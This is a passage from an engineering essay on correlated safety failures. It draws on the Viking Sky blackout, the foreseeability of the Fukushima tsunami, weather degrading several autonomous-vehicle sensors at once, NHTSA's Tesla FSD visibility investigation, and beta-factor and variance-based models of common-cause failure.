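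There were also warnings about the oil. According to Seatrade Cruise News, the tanks were 28 to 40 per cent full, while the engine manufacturer recommended 68 to 75 per cent. gCaptain reports that the system registered 18 low-oil alarms between 05:00 and 09:04 on the morning of the accident. The crew's heavy-weather checklist included adjusting the oil levels, and this item was logged as completed, but the crew had not added oil to the tanks since the ship left Tromsø two days earlier. The Nautilus Federation, an alliance of seafarers' unions, notes that none of the five sister ships in the class had instructions on how full to keep the tanks.

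NSIA found that nobody had calculated how far the ship could pitch and roll, or in what seas, before its oil tanks stopped working properly. The crew therefore had no way of knowing the safe limit. SOLAS specifies the angles of pitch and roll that machinery must tolerate, but does not clearly specify how long the motion lasts or what pattern it follows. The lesson for designers is to consider each environmental condition together with ordinary states of the equipment, such as a half-empty tank, and with other weather.

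The Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority (NSIA) concluded that the tank design did not comply with SOLAS, and that the ship should not have left Tromsø with one generator out of service. The Norwegian Maritime Authority's *Response to the NSIA report on the Viking Sky incident* maintains that the design did comply and that the low oil level caused the failure. It notes that the ships have had no further drops in oil pressure since they began carrying more oil. This is good evidence that the oil level mattered, but without a calculation it does not establish how rough a sea the tanks can tolerate. The Maritime Authority also believes that a fourth generator would probably not have prevented the blackout, because its tank was low too. If so, all four generators shared the same weakness.

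### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant off from the grid. The three running reactors shut down automatically but still needed cooling, which depended on emergency diesel generators. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami flooded the site. According to Japan's parliamentary Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission, the water destroyed the emergency generators, seawater pumps, wiring and battery supply of Units 1, 2 and 4. Unit 3 lost AC power at once and its batteries later. One air-cooled generator at Unit 6 survived. The three reactors that had been running melted down.

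The earthquake caused both the loss of the grid and the flood, so the two were never independent.

The commission's 2012 report concluded that the direct causes of the accident were "all foreseeable". It found that the regulators and the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power. The Japan Times' *NISA, Tepco knew in ’06 of Fukushima tsunami threat* (2012) describes an August 2006 paper that followed a study session attended by the nuclear regulator NISA and several utilities. The participants recognised that a 14-metre tsunami could flood the turbine buildings and disable power equipment.

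A separate committee appointed by the cabinet examined the common claim that the Fukushima disaster was "beyond assumptions". The *Executive Summary of the Final Report* (Investigation Committee on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations, 2012) distinguishes two meanings of the phrase. It can describe an event that even the best science could not predict, or one that people knew was possible but excluded as too improbable because they could not prepare for everything. The committee concluded that the second meaning applied to the tsunami, which exceeded 15 metres at the plant, according to its interim report.

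The committee also explains how such a line can end up in the wrong place. Estimates of tsunami probability used the few events with detailed records and left out older ones that historians knew about but whose size was hard to estimate. Japanese plants' severe-accident plans covered events that began inside the plant, but not earthquakes or tsunamis. NISA had started to review combined natural and nuclear disasters, but a request for a review reached the government's disaster council only three days before the earthquake.

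Japanese courts have since reached conflicting conclusions about whether the Fukushima tsunami was foreseeable. In July 2022, the Tokyo District Court ordered former TEPCO executives to pay 13 trillion yen in a shareholder lawsuit. The court considered a 2002 government earthquake assessment credible and the tsunami foreseeable. According to ABC News' *Japan court holds utility execs liable for Fukushima crisis* (2022), it found that flood protection, such as watertight reactor buildings, could have prevented the disaster. But in March 2025, Japan's Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of two former executives on criminal charges because it considered a tsunami of that size unforeseeable, Newsday reports. Three months later, the Tokyo High Court overturned the shareholders' award. JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025) explains that the judges did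 not consider the 2002 assessment a sufficient basis for requiring protection against such a large wave.

These rulings are a poor guide for designers, because the judges had to decide whether the evidence was strong enough to hold particular people responsible for not acting on it. Putting an event on a list for further study requires much less evidence. By that standard the tsunami was foreseeable, since the regulator and the industry had discussed one of almost the same height five years earlier. It is harder to say whether the evidence in 2006 also justified an expensive sea wall.

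### Where to draw the line

No designer can protect a ship or power station against every imaginable danger, and money spent on a very remote danger is not available for a likelier one. The cabinet's committee acknowledged this when it called the government's planning before the tsunami reasonable "to a certain extent". After an accident, people remember the warning that came true and forget those that did not, so a fair judgment of TEPCO would consider how many other warnings of similar strength it had in 2006 and what it would have cost to act on all of them.

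But those who decide that an event is too unlikely to consider are often those who would have to pay for protection. The parliamentary commission found that NISA told plant operators they didn't need to consider a total loss of power, because it was improbable and other measures were in place, and then asked the operators to write the justification. TEPCO opposed new safety rules partly because they would have weakened its position in possible lawsuits. After the accident, it quickly blamed the tsunami and denied that the earthquake had damaged safety equipment. The commission saw this as an attempt to avoid responsibility by blaming an unexpected event.

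Court rulings may strengthen this incentive. Hiroyuki Kawai, who led the shareholders' legal team, said the 2025 judgment would lead to serious nuclear accidents (Taipei Times, 2025). He was speaking for the losing side, but the concern is reasonable. If uncertain evidence protects managers from liability, they have less reason to pay for better evidence.

Designers can reduce both problems by treating whether a condition is foreseeable and what to do about it as separate questions. If they decide not to design for a condition, they can keep it on the list with the date, the evidence and the reason for the decision. An investigator can then see what people knew at the time, and a later reviewer can reopen the decision when the evidence changes. The cabinet's committee recommended a similar framework for continuing to examine "residual risks". Protection can also be partial. For example, watertight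 rooms may keep the generators running even when a tsunami floods the site.

RBAT contains a related rule for ships. Operators can restrict a ship's speed, where it sails or the weather in which it may leave port, and analysts may take these restrictions into account when they judge how bad an accident could be. But Kvinnesland and colleagues warn against using a restriction to justify leaving out a design feature. Even if a ship is never meant to sail in certain weather, its designers may still need to make it cope with that weather "to a reasonable extent".

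The rule makes sense because an operator can control a ship's speed but not the weather. If the forecast is wrong, or the engine fails and the ship drifts for two days, a ship banned from sailing in waves above four metres may still meet them. A shipowner therefore can't use the ban to justify an antenna mount that breaks in five-metre waves. The phrase "to a reasonable extent" doesn't specify how much stronger the mount should be, but the approving authority can start by checking how far the wave heights recorded on the route exceed four metres.

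## How weather and darkness degrade several sensors together

Once designers have listed a condition such as a rough, rainy night, they must work out which sensors it will degrade and whether any will keep working. This depends largely on wavelength, because the sensors rely on light or radio waves, and water drops in the air interfere far less with waves much longer than the drops.

### What the weather does to each sensor

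A camera usually depends on light from other sources. At night there is little of it, and because photons arrive at random, a dim picture is also noisy. The random error is about 1 per cent for a pixel that collects 10,000 photons and about 10 per cent for one that collects 100. A longer exposure gathers more light but blurs the picture when the ship moves. If the hull swings by 5 degrees a second, an exposure of a tenth of a second smears a distant light across half a degree, or 16 pixels in a camera that spreads 1,920 pixels over a 60-degree view.

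Fog scatters light out of the path between an object and the camera, and scatters other light into it. Liu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility*, a survey of sensors for ships, give the standard equation for the brightness g that the camera records:

g = f × t + A × (1 − t)

Here f is the object's brightness in clear air, t is the share of its light that gets through, and A is the brightness of the fog. Suppose a dark hull has a brightness of 0.1 and the fog behind it 0.8. In clear air they differ by 0.7. If only 5 per cent of the hull's light gets through, the hull has an apparent brightness of 0.765 and the difference shrinks to 0.035.

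Raindrops add bright streaks to a camera image, and snowflakes hide parts of it. Water on the lens is often worse, because a drop that close is out of focus and distorts a large part of the view. Liu, Song and colleagues simulate a night storm by applying darkness, rain and haze to the same image in turn, so each later effect acts on an already degraded image.

A thermal camera detects the infrared radiation that objects emit, so it works in complete darkness. Rain degrades its image by absorbing some of the radiation and by cooling wet surfaces towards the same temperature. Thick fog also absorbs and scatters some of the radiation. Spray on the camera's window is a particular problem because water, though transparent to the eye, is nearly opaque at these wavelengths.

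Darkness does not affect lidar, which supplies its own light, but fog weakens each pulse twice, on the way to the object and on the way back. If 10 per cent of the light survives the trip out, only 1 per cent survives the round trip. The software may also register reflections from raindrops, snowflakes and spray as obstacles.

Ships commonly carry two kinds of radar, X-band (wavelength about 3 centimetres) and S-band (about 10 centimetres). Fog has little effect on either because its droplets are so small. (Liu, Song and colleagues write that X-band radar "will fail in poor visibility conditions", which overstates the effect of fog.) Raindrops are larger, and a small drop returns an echo about 120 times stronger at 3 centimetres than at 10, because the echo falls with the fourth power of the wavelength. S-band radar therefore works much better in heavy rain, but its picture is coarser. According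 to the survey, it can separate objects only if their directions differ by at least 1 to 2.3 degrees. At two nautical miles, a fishing boat within about 65 to 150 metres of a larger ship can therefore merge with it into one echo.

High waves produce echoes at both wavelengths. Their crests can also block the line of sight from cameras, lidar and radar to a small boat, so adding a different kind of sensor to the same mast does not solve this problem.

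Satellite positioning uses wavelengths of roughly 20 to 25 centimetres, which pass through rain, fog and snow almost unchanged. Rain weakens the satellite link to shore because that link usually uses shorter wavelengths. The ship's rolling can still cause position errors. An antenna 30 metres above the roll axis moves about 10 metres sideways when the ship heels by 20 degrees, and the computer has to correct for this using motion sensors. If the corrections arrive late, the ship's calculated position swings from side to side.

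### Where the losses coincide

The ratings in this table are approximate judgments based on these mechanisms and the sources of interference that Liu, Song and colleagues list. The bottom two rows count only the five sensors that can detect other vessels.

| Sensor | Darkness | Thick fog | Heavy rain | Heavy snow | Spray on the sensor | High waves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Poor | Poor | Reduced | Poor | Poor | Reduced |
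| Thermal camera | Good | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced | Poor | Reduced |
| Lidar | Good | Poor | Reduced | Poor | Poor | Reduced |
| X-band radar | Good | Good | Reduced | Reduced | Good | Reduced |
| S-band radar | Good | Good | Good | Good | Good | Reduced |
| Satellite positioning | Good | Good | Good | Good | Good | Good, if corrected for roll |
| **Degraded together** | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
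| **Still good** | All but the camera | Both radars | S-band radar | S-band radar | Both radars | None |

Darkness alone is easy to design for, because every sensor except the ordinary camera keeps working. Fog affects both the camera and lidar, so adding lidar as a backup for the camera gives protection at night but little in fog. On the stormy night in the first section, all five sensors are degraded.

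Satellite positioning still works, but it gives only the ship's own position. The automatic identification system (AIS), which ships use to broadcast their positions by radio, also works in most weather. However, some small boats don't carry it, crews can switch it off, and the positions it broadcasts rely on satellite positioning too.

### Measurements on real roads

The best recent measurements come from road vehicles. Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *RAF*, tested car-detection software on K-Radar, a collection of 58 drives recorded with a camera, a lidar and a radar in weather from sunshine to heavy snow. They scored its performance on 17,536 test samples by average precision, a scale from 0 to 100 that rewards locating the cars and penalises false detections.

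They also sorted the drives by the state of the camera image. In 21 drives it was clear, in 28 the weather blocked part of it, and in 9 it was blocked so completely that no object was visible. These are the scores for one of the detectors they tested:

| Sensors used | Clear image | Partly blocked | Fully blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar and radar | 77.0 | 78.4 | 59.0 |
| Lidar, radar and camera, ordinary fusion | 81.5 | 77.5 | 55.6 |
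| Lidar, radar and camera, weighted by reliability | 80.4 | 82.1 | 59.0 |

The detector in the top row does not use the camera, yet its score is 18 points lower in the drives where the camera image was fully blocked. The weather that covered the lens probably also weakened the lidar and radar.

The 18 points are a rough measure of the weather's effect, because each column contains different drives. The same detector scored 76.8 in normal weather and 89.7 in fog, presumably because the foggy drives contained easier scenes. Comparisons within a column are more reliable, since they use the same recordings.

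Park and colleagues tested no sensor entirely by itself, but their results show how much one sensor adds to the others. They tested another detector, called CRN, with a camera and radar and then with lidar as well:

| Weather | Camera and radar | With lidar added | Gain from lidar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 39.9 | 71.1 | 31.2 |
| Rain | 40.0 | 67.1 | 27.1 |
| Sleet | 32.4 | 44.3 | 11.9 |
| Heavy snow | 40.4 | 49.1 | 8.7 |

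In heavy snow the lidar still helped, but it added little more than a quarter of what it added in normal weather. An engineer who had measured its value on clear days would have greatly overestimated it as a backup in snow. With ordinary fusion, the camera added 4.5 points when its image was clear but took away 3.4 when the image was fully blocked.

### Benchmarks that corrupt two sensors at once

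Researchers can't control the weather, so many of them add artificial corruption to recordings made in better conditions, which lets them compare the same scene with and without it. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *MSC-Bench*, applied 16 kinds of corruption to recordings from nuScenes, a widely used collection of drives. Five affect only the camera or only the lidar, five affect both in a related way, as fog and snow do, and six pair a camera fault with a separate lidar fault.

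The researchers tested six detectors that combine a camera and lidar. They applied each of 16 corruptions at three levels of severity and calculated the average share of its score on clean data that each detector kept. Across all the corruptions, the detectors kept between 55 and 67 per cent. The detector with the best score on clean data kept 62 per cent, so a designer who chose by results in good conditions would not have chosen the most robust detector.

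Losing either most camera views or a large share of the lidar echoes had little effect on performance, but losing both together reduced it substantially. This is the pattern to expect from redundant sensors. However, removing many of the lidar's beams caused a large drop even with the cameras intact, which suggests that the detectors relied more on the lidar.

MSC-Bench tested four programs that map lanes and crossings from camera and lidar data. Simulated snow cut their scores from 62–75 to 19–24. Snow hides road markings from the camera and weakens the lidar's reflections from the road.

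In fog, the detectors held up fairly well at visibilities of 300 and 150 metres, then got much worse at 50. A simple calculation suggests why. Visibility is commonly defined as the distance at which fog reduces contrast to 5 per cent of its clear-air value. If the fog weakens laser light about as much as visible light, the signals from an object 50 metres away are as follows:

| Visibility | Camera contrast remaining | Lidar echo remaining |
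|---|---|---|
| 300 m | 61% | 37% |
| 150 m | 37% | 14% |
| 50 m | 5% | 0.25% |

The camera and lidar each lose a moderate amount of signal at first and nearly all of it at the end. The same fog causes both losses, so they become severe at about the same point. A car radar would lose almost nothing over this distance. Testers who stopped at 150 metres could easily conclude that a camera and lidar together can handle fog.

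*MambaFusion* (2026) reports a loss of about 9 per cent for another fused detector, whose score fell from 74.9 to an average of 68.5 across the 20 corruptions in the nuScenes-C benchmark. Many of those corruptions are unrelated to weather, and the average doesn't show where the detector did poorly. It did better than an earlier system in simulated rain but worse in snow, which degrades both sensors and leaves the software with less usable data. The 9 per cent loss also can't be compared with the much larger losses in MSC-Bench because, as *Repair Before You Fuse* (2026) points out, benchmarks differ in how they corrupt the data, how severely they do it and how they score the results.

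Simulation also leaves out combinations of conditions. In the nuScenes-C settings used by *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (2026), fog dims the camera image and deletes lidar points, more of them at long range, while snow adds false lidar points. Night changes only the camera image. These are separate tests, so none combines fog with night. MSC-Bench adds neither rain nor darkness, and its six double failures combine faults rather than weather conditions. These scores are therefore probably optimistic for the crewless ship in a night storm.

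### Why fusion helps and how it goes wrong

Fusion combines data from several sensors into one estimate of what is around the vehicle. It helps because a camera can tell a buoy from a boat but measures distance poorly, lidar measures distance precisely but only at fairly short range, and radar works in fog but gives a coarse picture. When weather removes one kind of information, the software may still have enough of the other kinds.

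Designers can also add sensors to fill a particular gap. *SAMFusion* (2025) describes a system with a colour camera, lidar, radar and a gated near-infrared camera. A gated camera sends out a flash and opens its shutter only when light reflected from a chosen distance should arrive, so it excludes most of the glare from nearer fog.

Fusion software usually learns from examples how much weight to give each input. If most of the examples come from clear days, the camera is nearly always useful, so few examples train the software to ignore it. On a wet night, the camera still sends a picture every fraction of a second in the usual format, and the software may keep using these degraded pictures. This is harder to handle than a broken cable, which causes an obvious loss of signal.

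Some developers prepare for a missing sensor by hiding one during training. *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* describes a system that received data from both sensors in half of its training examples, only the camera in a quarter and only the lidar in a quarter. This teaches the software to manage with one sensor, but not necessarily to notice when one of two active sensors has become misleading.

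Park and colleagues addressed that problem directly. Their method works as follows:

1. During training, each camera image has a label that marks it as clear, partly blocked or fully blocked.
2. The software compares what the camera recorded at a point with what the lidar and radar recorded there. It learns to give high similarity scores in clear images and low ones in blocked images.
3. These scores train another part of the software to estimate, from the camera image alone, how reliable each area is, on a scale from 0 to 1.
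4. While driving, the software multiplies the camera data for each area by 0.2 + 0.8R, where R is the estimated reliability. Fully reliable data pass unchanged, and only a fifth of the signal from a wholly unreliable area remains.

In the fully blocked drives, this brought the score back to 59.0, the same as lidar and radar without the camera. It could hardly go higher, because the camera provided no useful information. In the partly blocked drives, the score was 3.7 points higher than with lidar and radar alone, because the software could use the clean parts of the image and give less weight to the rest.

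The labels were essential. When the software learned its own weights without labels showing which images were blocked, the overall score fell from 78.6 to 76.4. Adding a component meant to estimate reliability can therefore make a system worse, so designers need to test it in the weather it is intended for.

The method uses the lidar and radar as a reference for judging the camera, but it does not estimate whether they are reliable themselves. Park and colleagues leave this to future work. Until then, software of this kind can give less weight to a camera covered in spray during a storm, but it may still accept a radar image full of wave echoes.

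### From sensor errors to ship movements

Results from cars don't apply directly to ships. *NavEYE* (2026), which describes a sensor system for surface vessels, notes that ships often have to detect each other at several nautical miles, beyond the useful range of lidar. It adds that marine radar works so differently from car radar that fusion methods are hard to transfer. The road studies are good evidence that shared weather weakens several sensors at once, but their scores are a poor guide to how far away a ship would detect a fishing boat.

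Detection scores also don't measure how the vehicle will respond to degraded sensor data. According to *ObsDriveBench* (2026), most research treats bad weather as a sensing problem and has hardly explored how it affects the vehicle's decisions.

One maritime study does examine collision-avoidance decisions. In *Leveraging Collision Avoidance Robustness to Establish Situational Awareness Requirements*, Løvoll, Karolius and colleagues (2025), most of them at DNV, simulated a ship that has to avoid another vessel. They added random errors to the other vessel's measured position and ran each situation 1,000 times at each level of error.

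When the two ships' paths crossed, the average closest distance between them was 358 metres with perfect information. It fell to about 330 metres once the typical position error reached 8 metres. When the ships met head-on, the distance fell from 374 metres to about 365, and only after the error exceeded 15 metres. The ship also made more large course changes as the errors grew, whereas the collision regulations call for few and obvious manoeuvres so that other crews can tell what a ship is doing.

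The simulated errors were mild, so the loss of 28 metres, or 8 per cent, may understate the effect of a real storm. The errors varied at random around the correct position, so the software could smooth many of them out over time. In a storm, the radar might lose a small boat among the waves for a minute, or water on a lens might shift the boat's apparent direction the same way in every image, and averaging would not remove these errors. The simulated sea was also calm, and Løvoll and colleagues acknowledge that they did not base the errors on measurements from real sensors. Repeating the simulation with recorded sensor errors and with waves that also weaken the steering would make the results more informative for the storm-bound ship.

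### The dispute over camera-only driving

One storm can degrade several sensors, which raises the question of how much a vehicle gains from having more than one kind. The American carmaker Tesla relies on cameras alone. It began to remove radar from its cars in 2021 and ultrasonic sensors in 2022. Its Full Self-Driving software (FSD) steers, accelerates and brakes, but a driver must supervise the version in customers' cars.

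试驾备忘录 (2026), in *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？*, a Chinese motoring column that AI wrote from public information, summarises Tesla's reasons for relying on cameras. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argues that contradictory data from several types of sensor confuse the system, and that this is more dangerous than relying on one type. Tesla developed a precise radar and fitted it to some cars, but abandoned it because, the company says, it lowered the system's effective signal-to-noise ratio. Tesla considers it better to train the software on the enormous amount of video its cars record. An FSD update in November 2026 changed how the software controls speed in bad weather.

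The column contrasts this with China, where most large carmakers combine several types of sensor and treat lidar as a safety backup. Lidar units there now cost roughly 1,000 yuan, and manufacturers fit them to cars that sell for about 100,000 yuan. An expert from a lidar maker argues that difficult road conditions may be rare for the industry, but that for a driver who encounters them the probability is 100 per cent. The expert's company has an interest in selling lidar, but the argument does not depend on that.

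Musk has reportedly been less categorical in private. The Chinese technology outlet 快科技 (2026), in *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件*, relays a report from the electric-vehicle news site Electrek about a message he sent. According to the report, he conceded that high-resolution radar with cameras would be better than cameras alone, but objected that no satisfactory radar existed at the time. If this second-hand account is accurate, part of the dispute is about the quality of the available radars rather than the principle of combining sensors.

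Tesla's argument about conflicting inputs has merit. When a camera shows a clear road and the radar reports an obstacle, the computer cannot tell from the disagreement alone which is right. If it brakes every time, it will brake for many false echoes, and if it ignores the radar, the radar adds nothing. Experiments by Park and colleagues support the argument. Their detector performed worse when it used ordinary fusion with a blocked camera than when it left the camera out. More sensors also need more computing, and adding the camera and the reliability estimate slowed their detector from 5.4 frames a second to 4.2.

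The same experiment supports the claim that careless fusion can be worse than no fusion, but it does not settle the matter in Tesla's favour. In the drives where the camera was fully blocked, weighting it by its reliability removed the harm, and the lidar and radar still found many of the cars. Software with only those camera images would have had no visible objects to detect.

Disagreement between sensors can also reveal a problem. If the radar tracks a vehicle that the camera does not show, one of them is wrong, and the system can slow down or alert the driver before identifying which. A car with only cameras has to use the images themselves to check whether they are still reliable, and overlapping cameras that face the sun may all have the same problem.

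### The US investigation of Tesla's software

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, is investigating whether Tesla's cars make that judgment well enough. The investigation began in October 2024 with four reported crashes. By March 2026 the number had grown to nine, with one death and one injury.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports the findings of the first phase. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, such as glare and airborne dust, or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each the software lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

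Tesla already had software to detect camera degradation. It started work on an update on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported a fatal crash from the previous November to NHTSA. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes had it been installed. Tesla has also said that a technique it calls direct photon counting eliminates degradation from glare, but NHTSA did not know when Tesla had introduced it or in which cars.

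On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles. The analysis will focus on whether the system can detect degraded visibility and alert the driver with enough time to respond (NHTSA, 2026). The alleged defect is therefore a failure to detect and warn, rather than the lack of radar. A camera-only car could avoid it by warning the driver early. Radar would not rule it out, because the software could still fail to detect that the car's sensors had degraded.

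NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, asks for all material related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". The agency considers the document particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The letter does not reveal the document's contents.

The letter describes glare, fog and airborne dust as relatively common during driving, so they are foreseeable. Its definition of reduced visibility excludes ordinary rain and darkness, which wipers and headlights may overcome. Ship designers could make the same distinction between conditions the vessel can overcome and those it can't, although a lens on a mast may have no wiper to clear rain.

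Several of NHTSA's questions to Tesla concern the driver, who is the backup when the cameras fail. The agency asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024. It also asks whether some of the company's public statements are accurate, including Musk's "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". Drivers who believe this have little reason to watch the road more closely in fog, so the statement could weaken the human backup in the same conditions that impair the cameras.

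Nine crashes are too few to show whether camera-only cars are more dangerous in poor visibility than cars with radar or lidar. Comparing them would require crash rates for both kinds of car per mile driven in fog or glare. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage, though not broken down by weather, and for the distances at which its system detects objects in fog, smoke and glare. NHTSA also believes that gaps in Tesla's data and labelling could have led to under-reporting of crashes.

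Tesla's answers were due by 12 August 2026. 试驾备忘录 still treated the investigation as open on 5 December. A panel would consider whether NHTSA should force a recall if the agency finds a safety defect and Tesla does not issue one, according to E&E News' *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla's 'full self-driving' mode*.

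## Calculating the chance that safeguards fail together

The product rule multiplies the separate chances of independent failures to get the chance that they all happen together, which makes backups look very effective. If a radar and a lidar each miss a fishing boat on the ship's course once in 100 encounters, both would miss it once in 10,000. Adding a third, equally good sensor would reduce that to once in a million.

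Littlewood (1996) points out in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* that if copies of a part failed independently, engineers could use enough of them to build an arbitrarily reliable system from arbitrarily unreliable parts. He calls such results little more than mathematical curiosities, because complete independence is rarely, and probably never, a justified assumption. Engineers account for dependent failures in two main ways. They either add a fixed allowance for shared failures, or calculate the risk separately for each condition and then take an average.

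### The beta-factor model

The fixed allowance, β (beta), is the share of a component's failures in which all its copies fail at once. Karl Fleming introduced the β-factor model in 1974 for nuclear power. According to Govardhan Rao's *Towards an Improved β-factor Estimation for Safety-Critical Railway Systems* (2026), it remains the most widely used model in the nuclear, railway and process industries, largely because it needs only one extra number.

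Let Q be the chance that one copy fails when the system needs it. The model splits Q into a part with separate causes, (1 − β)Q, and a part with shared causes, βQ. For two copies, either of which is enough:

P(both fail) ≈ ((1 − β)Q)² + βQ

The table shows the result for a β of 5 per cent.

| Chance that one copy fails | Both fail, if independent | Both fail, with β = 5% | Part due to shared causes |
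|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.014 | 36% |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.00059 | 85% |
| 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.000051 | 98% |

Shared causes account for a larger share of the risk as components become more reliable, because the first term shrinks with the square of Q and the second only in proportion to Q. Adding copies also soon stops helping. When Q is 0.01, a third copy lowers the chance of all copies failing from 0.00059 to 0.0005, and more copies cannot bring it below that.

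Most engineers have too few failures on record to measure β, so IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, provides a checklist of 37 questions about eight kinds of defence, such as physical separation, diversity, staff training and environmental testing. Engineers use the total score to look up β in a table. For sensors and for devices such as valves, β is 1, 2, 5 or 10 per cent. For the computers between them, it is 0.5, 1, 2 or 5 per cent. Older data suggested higher values. Littlewood cites a British report from 1981 that put β between 7 and 40 per cent.

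Govardhan Rao thinks the checklist's results are often too cautious, which can lead companies to add safety features they don't need. But she also examined past railway safety events and found that most of the common-cause failures came from operations, whereas the standard focuses on design. A good design score may therefore be a poor predictor of the failures a railway will have.

A constant β suits hardware reasonably well. If a factory ships a batch of bad bearings, or a technician miscalibrates both sensors, the shared fault can show itself on any day of the year. (Identical software is a special case. As Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp (2023), in *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure*, explain, identical copies with identical inputs give no protection at all against a software fault, so β for such faults is effectively 100 per cent.)

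The beta-factor model fits weather badly because it uses a single value, β, for the fraction of failures that components share. Two cameras on a mast share almost none of their failures on a calm day and many in a storm, so β is an average that depends on how many storms the ship meets. A value measured in a sheltered fjord would be too low for the North Atlantic.

The model also assumes that shared failures decrease in proportion to other failures. If engineers halve Q, the formula halves βQ too. Littlewood doubts this even for ordinary equipment, because work that makes each channel more reliable may not reduce the common faults, and β would then rise as the components improve. The assumption clearly fails for spray on a camera lens, which a better shutter does not prevent.

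In this model, a shared cause always disables every copy. A real storm may blind one camera but leave the next working for another minute, so a third camera adds some protection, though much less than the product rule implies.

### Averaging over conditions

A better method for weather comes from a problem in software. In the 1980s some engineers hoped that if several teams wrote the same program separately, the programs would fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed at NASA that this does not follow, even if the teams never communicate, because some inputs are harder than others and tend to defeat everybody. (Later experiments with separately written programs agreed.)

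Two coins can illustrate how a shared condition makes safeguards more likely to fail together, with tails standing for failure. Under one condition, each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another, with probability 0.6. Someone picks one of these equally likely conditions at random and tosses both coins under it. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, so the product rule gives 0.25 for two tails. The true probability is 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, because both coins respond to the same condition even though neither affects the other.

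For safeguards, let θ (theta) be the chance that a safeguard fails in a given condition. The derivation takes three steps:

1. Within one condition, two similar safeguards fail independently, so the chance that both fail is θ × θ = θ².
2. Conditions vary, so the overall chance is the average of θ² over all of them, each weighted by how often it occurs. Mathematicians write this average as E[θ²].
3. The variance of θ, which measures how much θ differs between conditions, is by definition Var(θ) = E[θ²] − (E[θ])². Rearranged, this gives:

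P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The term (E[θ])² is the product rule's estimate of the chance that both safeguards fail, and the variance is the error in that estimate. The variance is positive unless θ is the same in every condition, so for two similar safeguards the product rule underestimates this chance whenever θ varies between conditions.

R. P. Hughes arrived at much the same model for hardware in 1987, and Littlewood explains the reasoning using two emergency cooling pumps. If the first pump fails to start, that is evidence of a stressful environment, in which the second is more likely to fail too. The probability that the second fails, given that the first has failed, is E[θ] + Var(θ)/E[θ].

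Programs with a low failure rate can still fail together. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical cases, a program fails on average twice in 10,000 inputs, and no input causes more than a tenth of all programs to fail. If the programs failed independently, a majority vote among five would fail less than once in a billion inputs. Because some inputs cause more programs to fail than others do, achieving that rate takes seventeen programs.

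Adding voters makes a majority vote less reliable in any condition where θ exceeds one half, since the majority is then usually wrong. With θ at 0.6, a vote among three fails 65 per cent of the time and a vote among five fails 68 per cent of the time.

### The storm in numbers

Suppose heavy weather at night fills 2 per cent of the crewless cargo ship's operating time. Each of its safeguards fails with probability 0.3 in those hours and 0.001 in all others. (The figures are invented.) The average is:

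E[θ] = 0.02 × 0.3 + 0.98 × 0.001 = 0.00698

A surveyor who saw only this average would think well of the safeguard, which works more than 99 per cent of the time. For two of them, the product rule gives 0.00698² = 0.0000487. The true figure is:

E[θ²] = 0.02 × 0.3² + 0.98 × 0.001² = 0.0018

That is about 37 times higher. The next table adds two choices for a third safeguard. One is the same kind as the first two, and the other has the same average of 0.00698 but is unaffected by the weather.

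| Safeguards | Chance that all fail | About one time in |
|---|---|---|
| Two, by the product rule | 0.0000487 | 20,500 |
| Two of the same kind | 0.0018 | 555 |
| Three of the same kind | 0.00054 | 1,850 |
| Two of the same kind and one indifferent to weather | 0.0000126 | 79,500 |

The two candidates for the third safeguard are equally reliable according to their data sheets, but the one unaffected by heavy weather and darkness makes the ship about 43 times safer by this measure than the other would. More than 99.9 per cent of the double failures happen in heavy weather at night, when a third safeguard of the same kind as the first two would still fail three times in ten.

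The chance of losing every safeguard therefore depends mostly on how each one performs in the worst condition they share. If engineers eliminated every fair-weather failure of the first two safeguards, the chance of losing both would stay at 0.0018. If they instead halved the failure rate in storms to 0.15, it would fall to a quarter of that, 0.00045. A third safeguard can be worth adding even if it is rather poor. One that fails once in 20 times in any weather fails seven times as often on average as the others, but with it the chance of losing all three is 0.00009, a sixth of what it would be with a third safeguard of the same kind as the first two.

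Even with the highest β in the IEC 61508 table for sensors, 10 per cent, the beta-factor model gives a probability of 0.00074 that two safeguards fail together, less than half the true figure.

A weight taken straight from weather records can understate the risk. The 2 per cent is a share of operating time, but a safeguard matters only when the ship needs it, and that may happen more often in storms, when engines stop and small boats are hard to see. If heavy weather at night accounts for 10 per cent of dangerous situations, the chance that both safeguards fail in a dangerous situation is 0.009, five times the figure in the table.

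### How diversity changes the result

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both safeguards find the same conditions difficult. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped that assumption. If safeguard A fails with probability θA in a given condition and safeguard B with probability θB, then:

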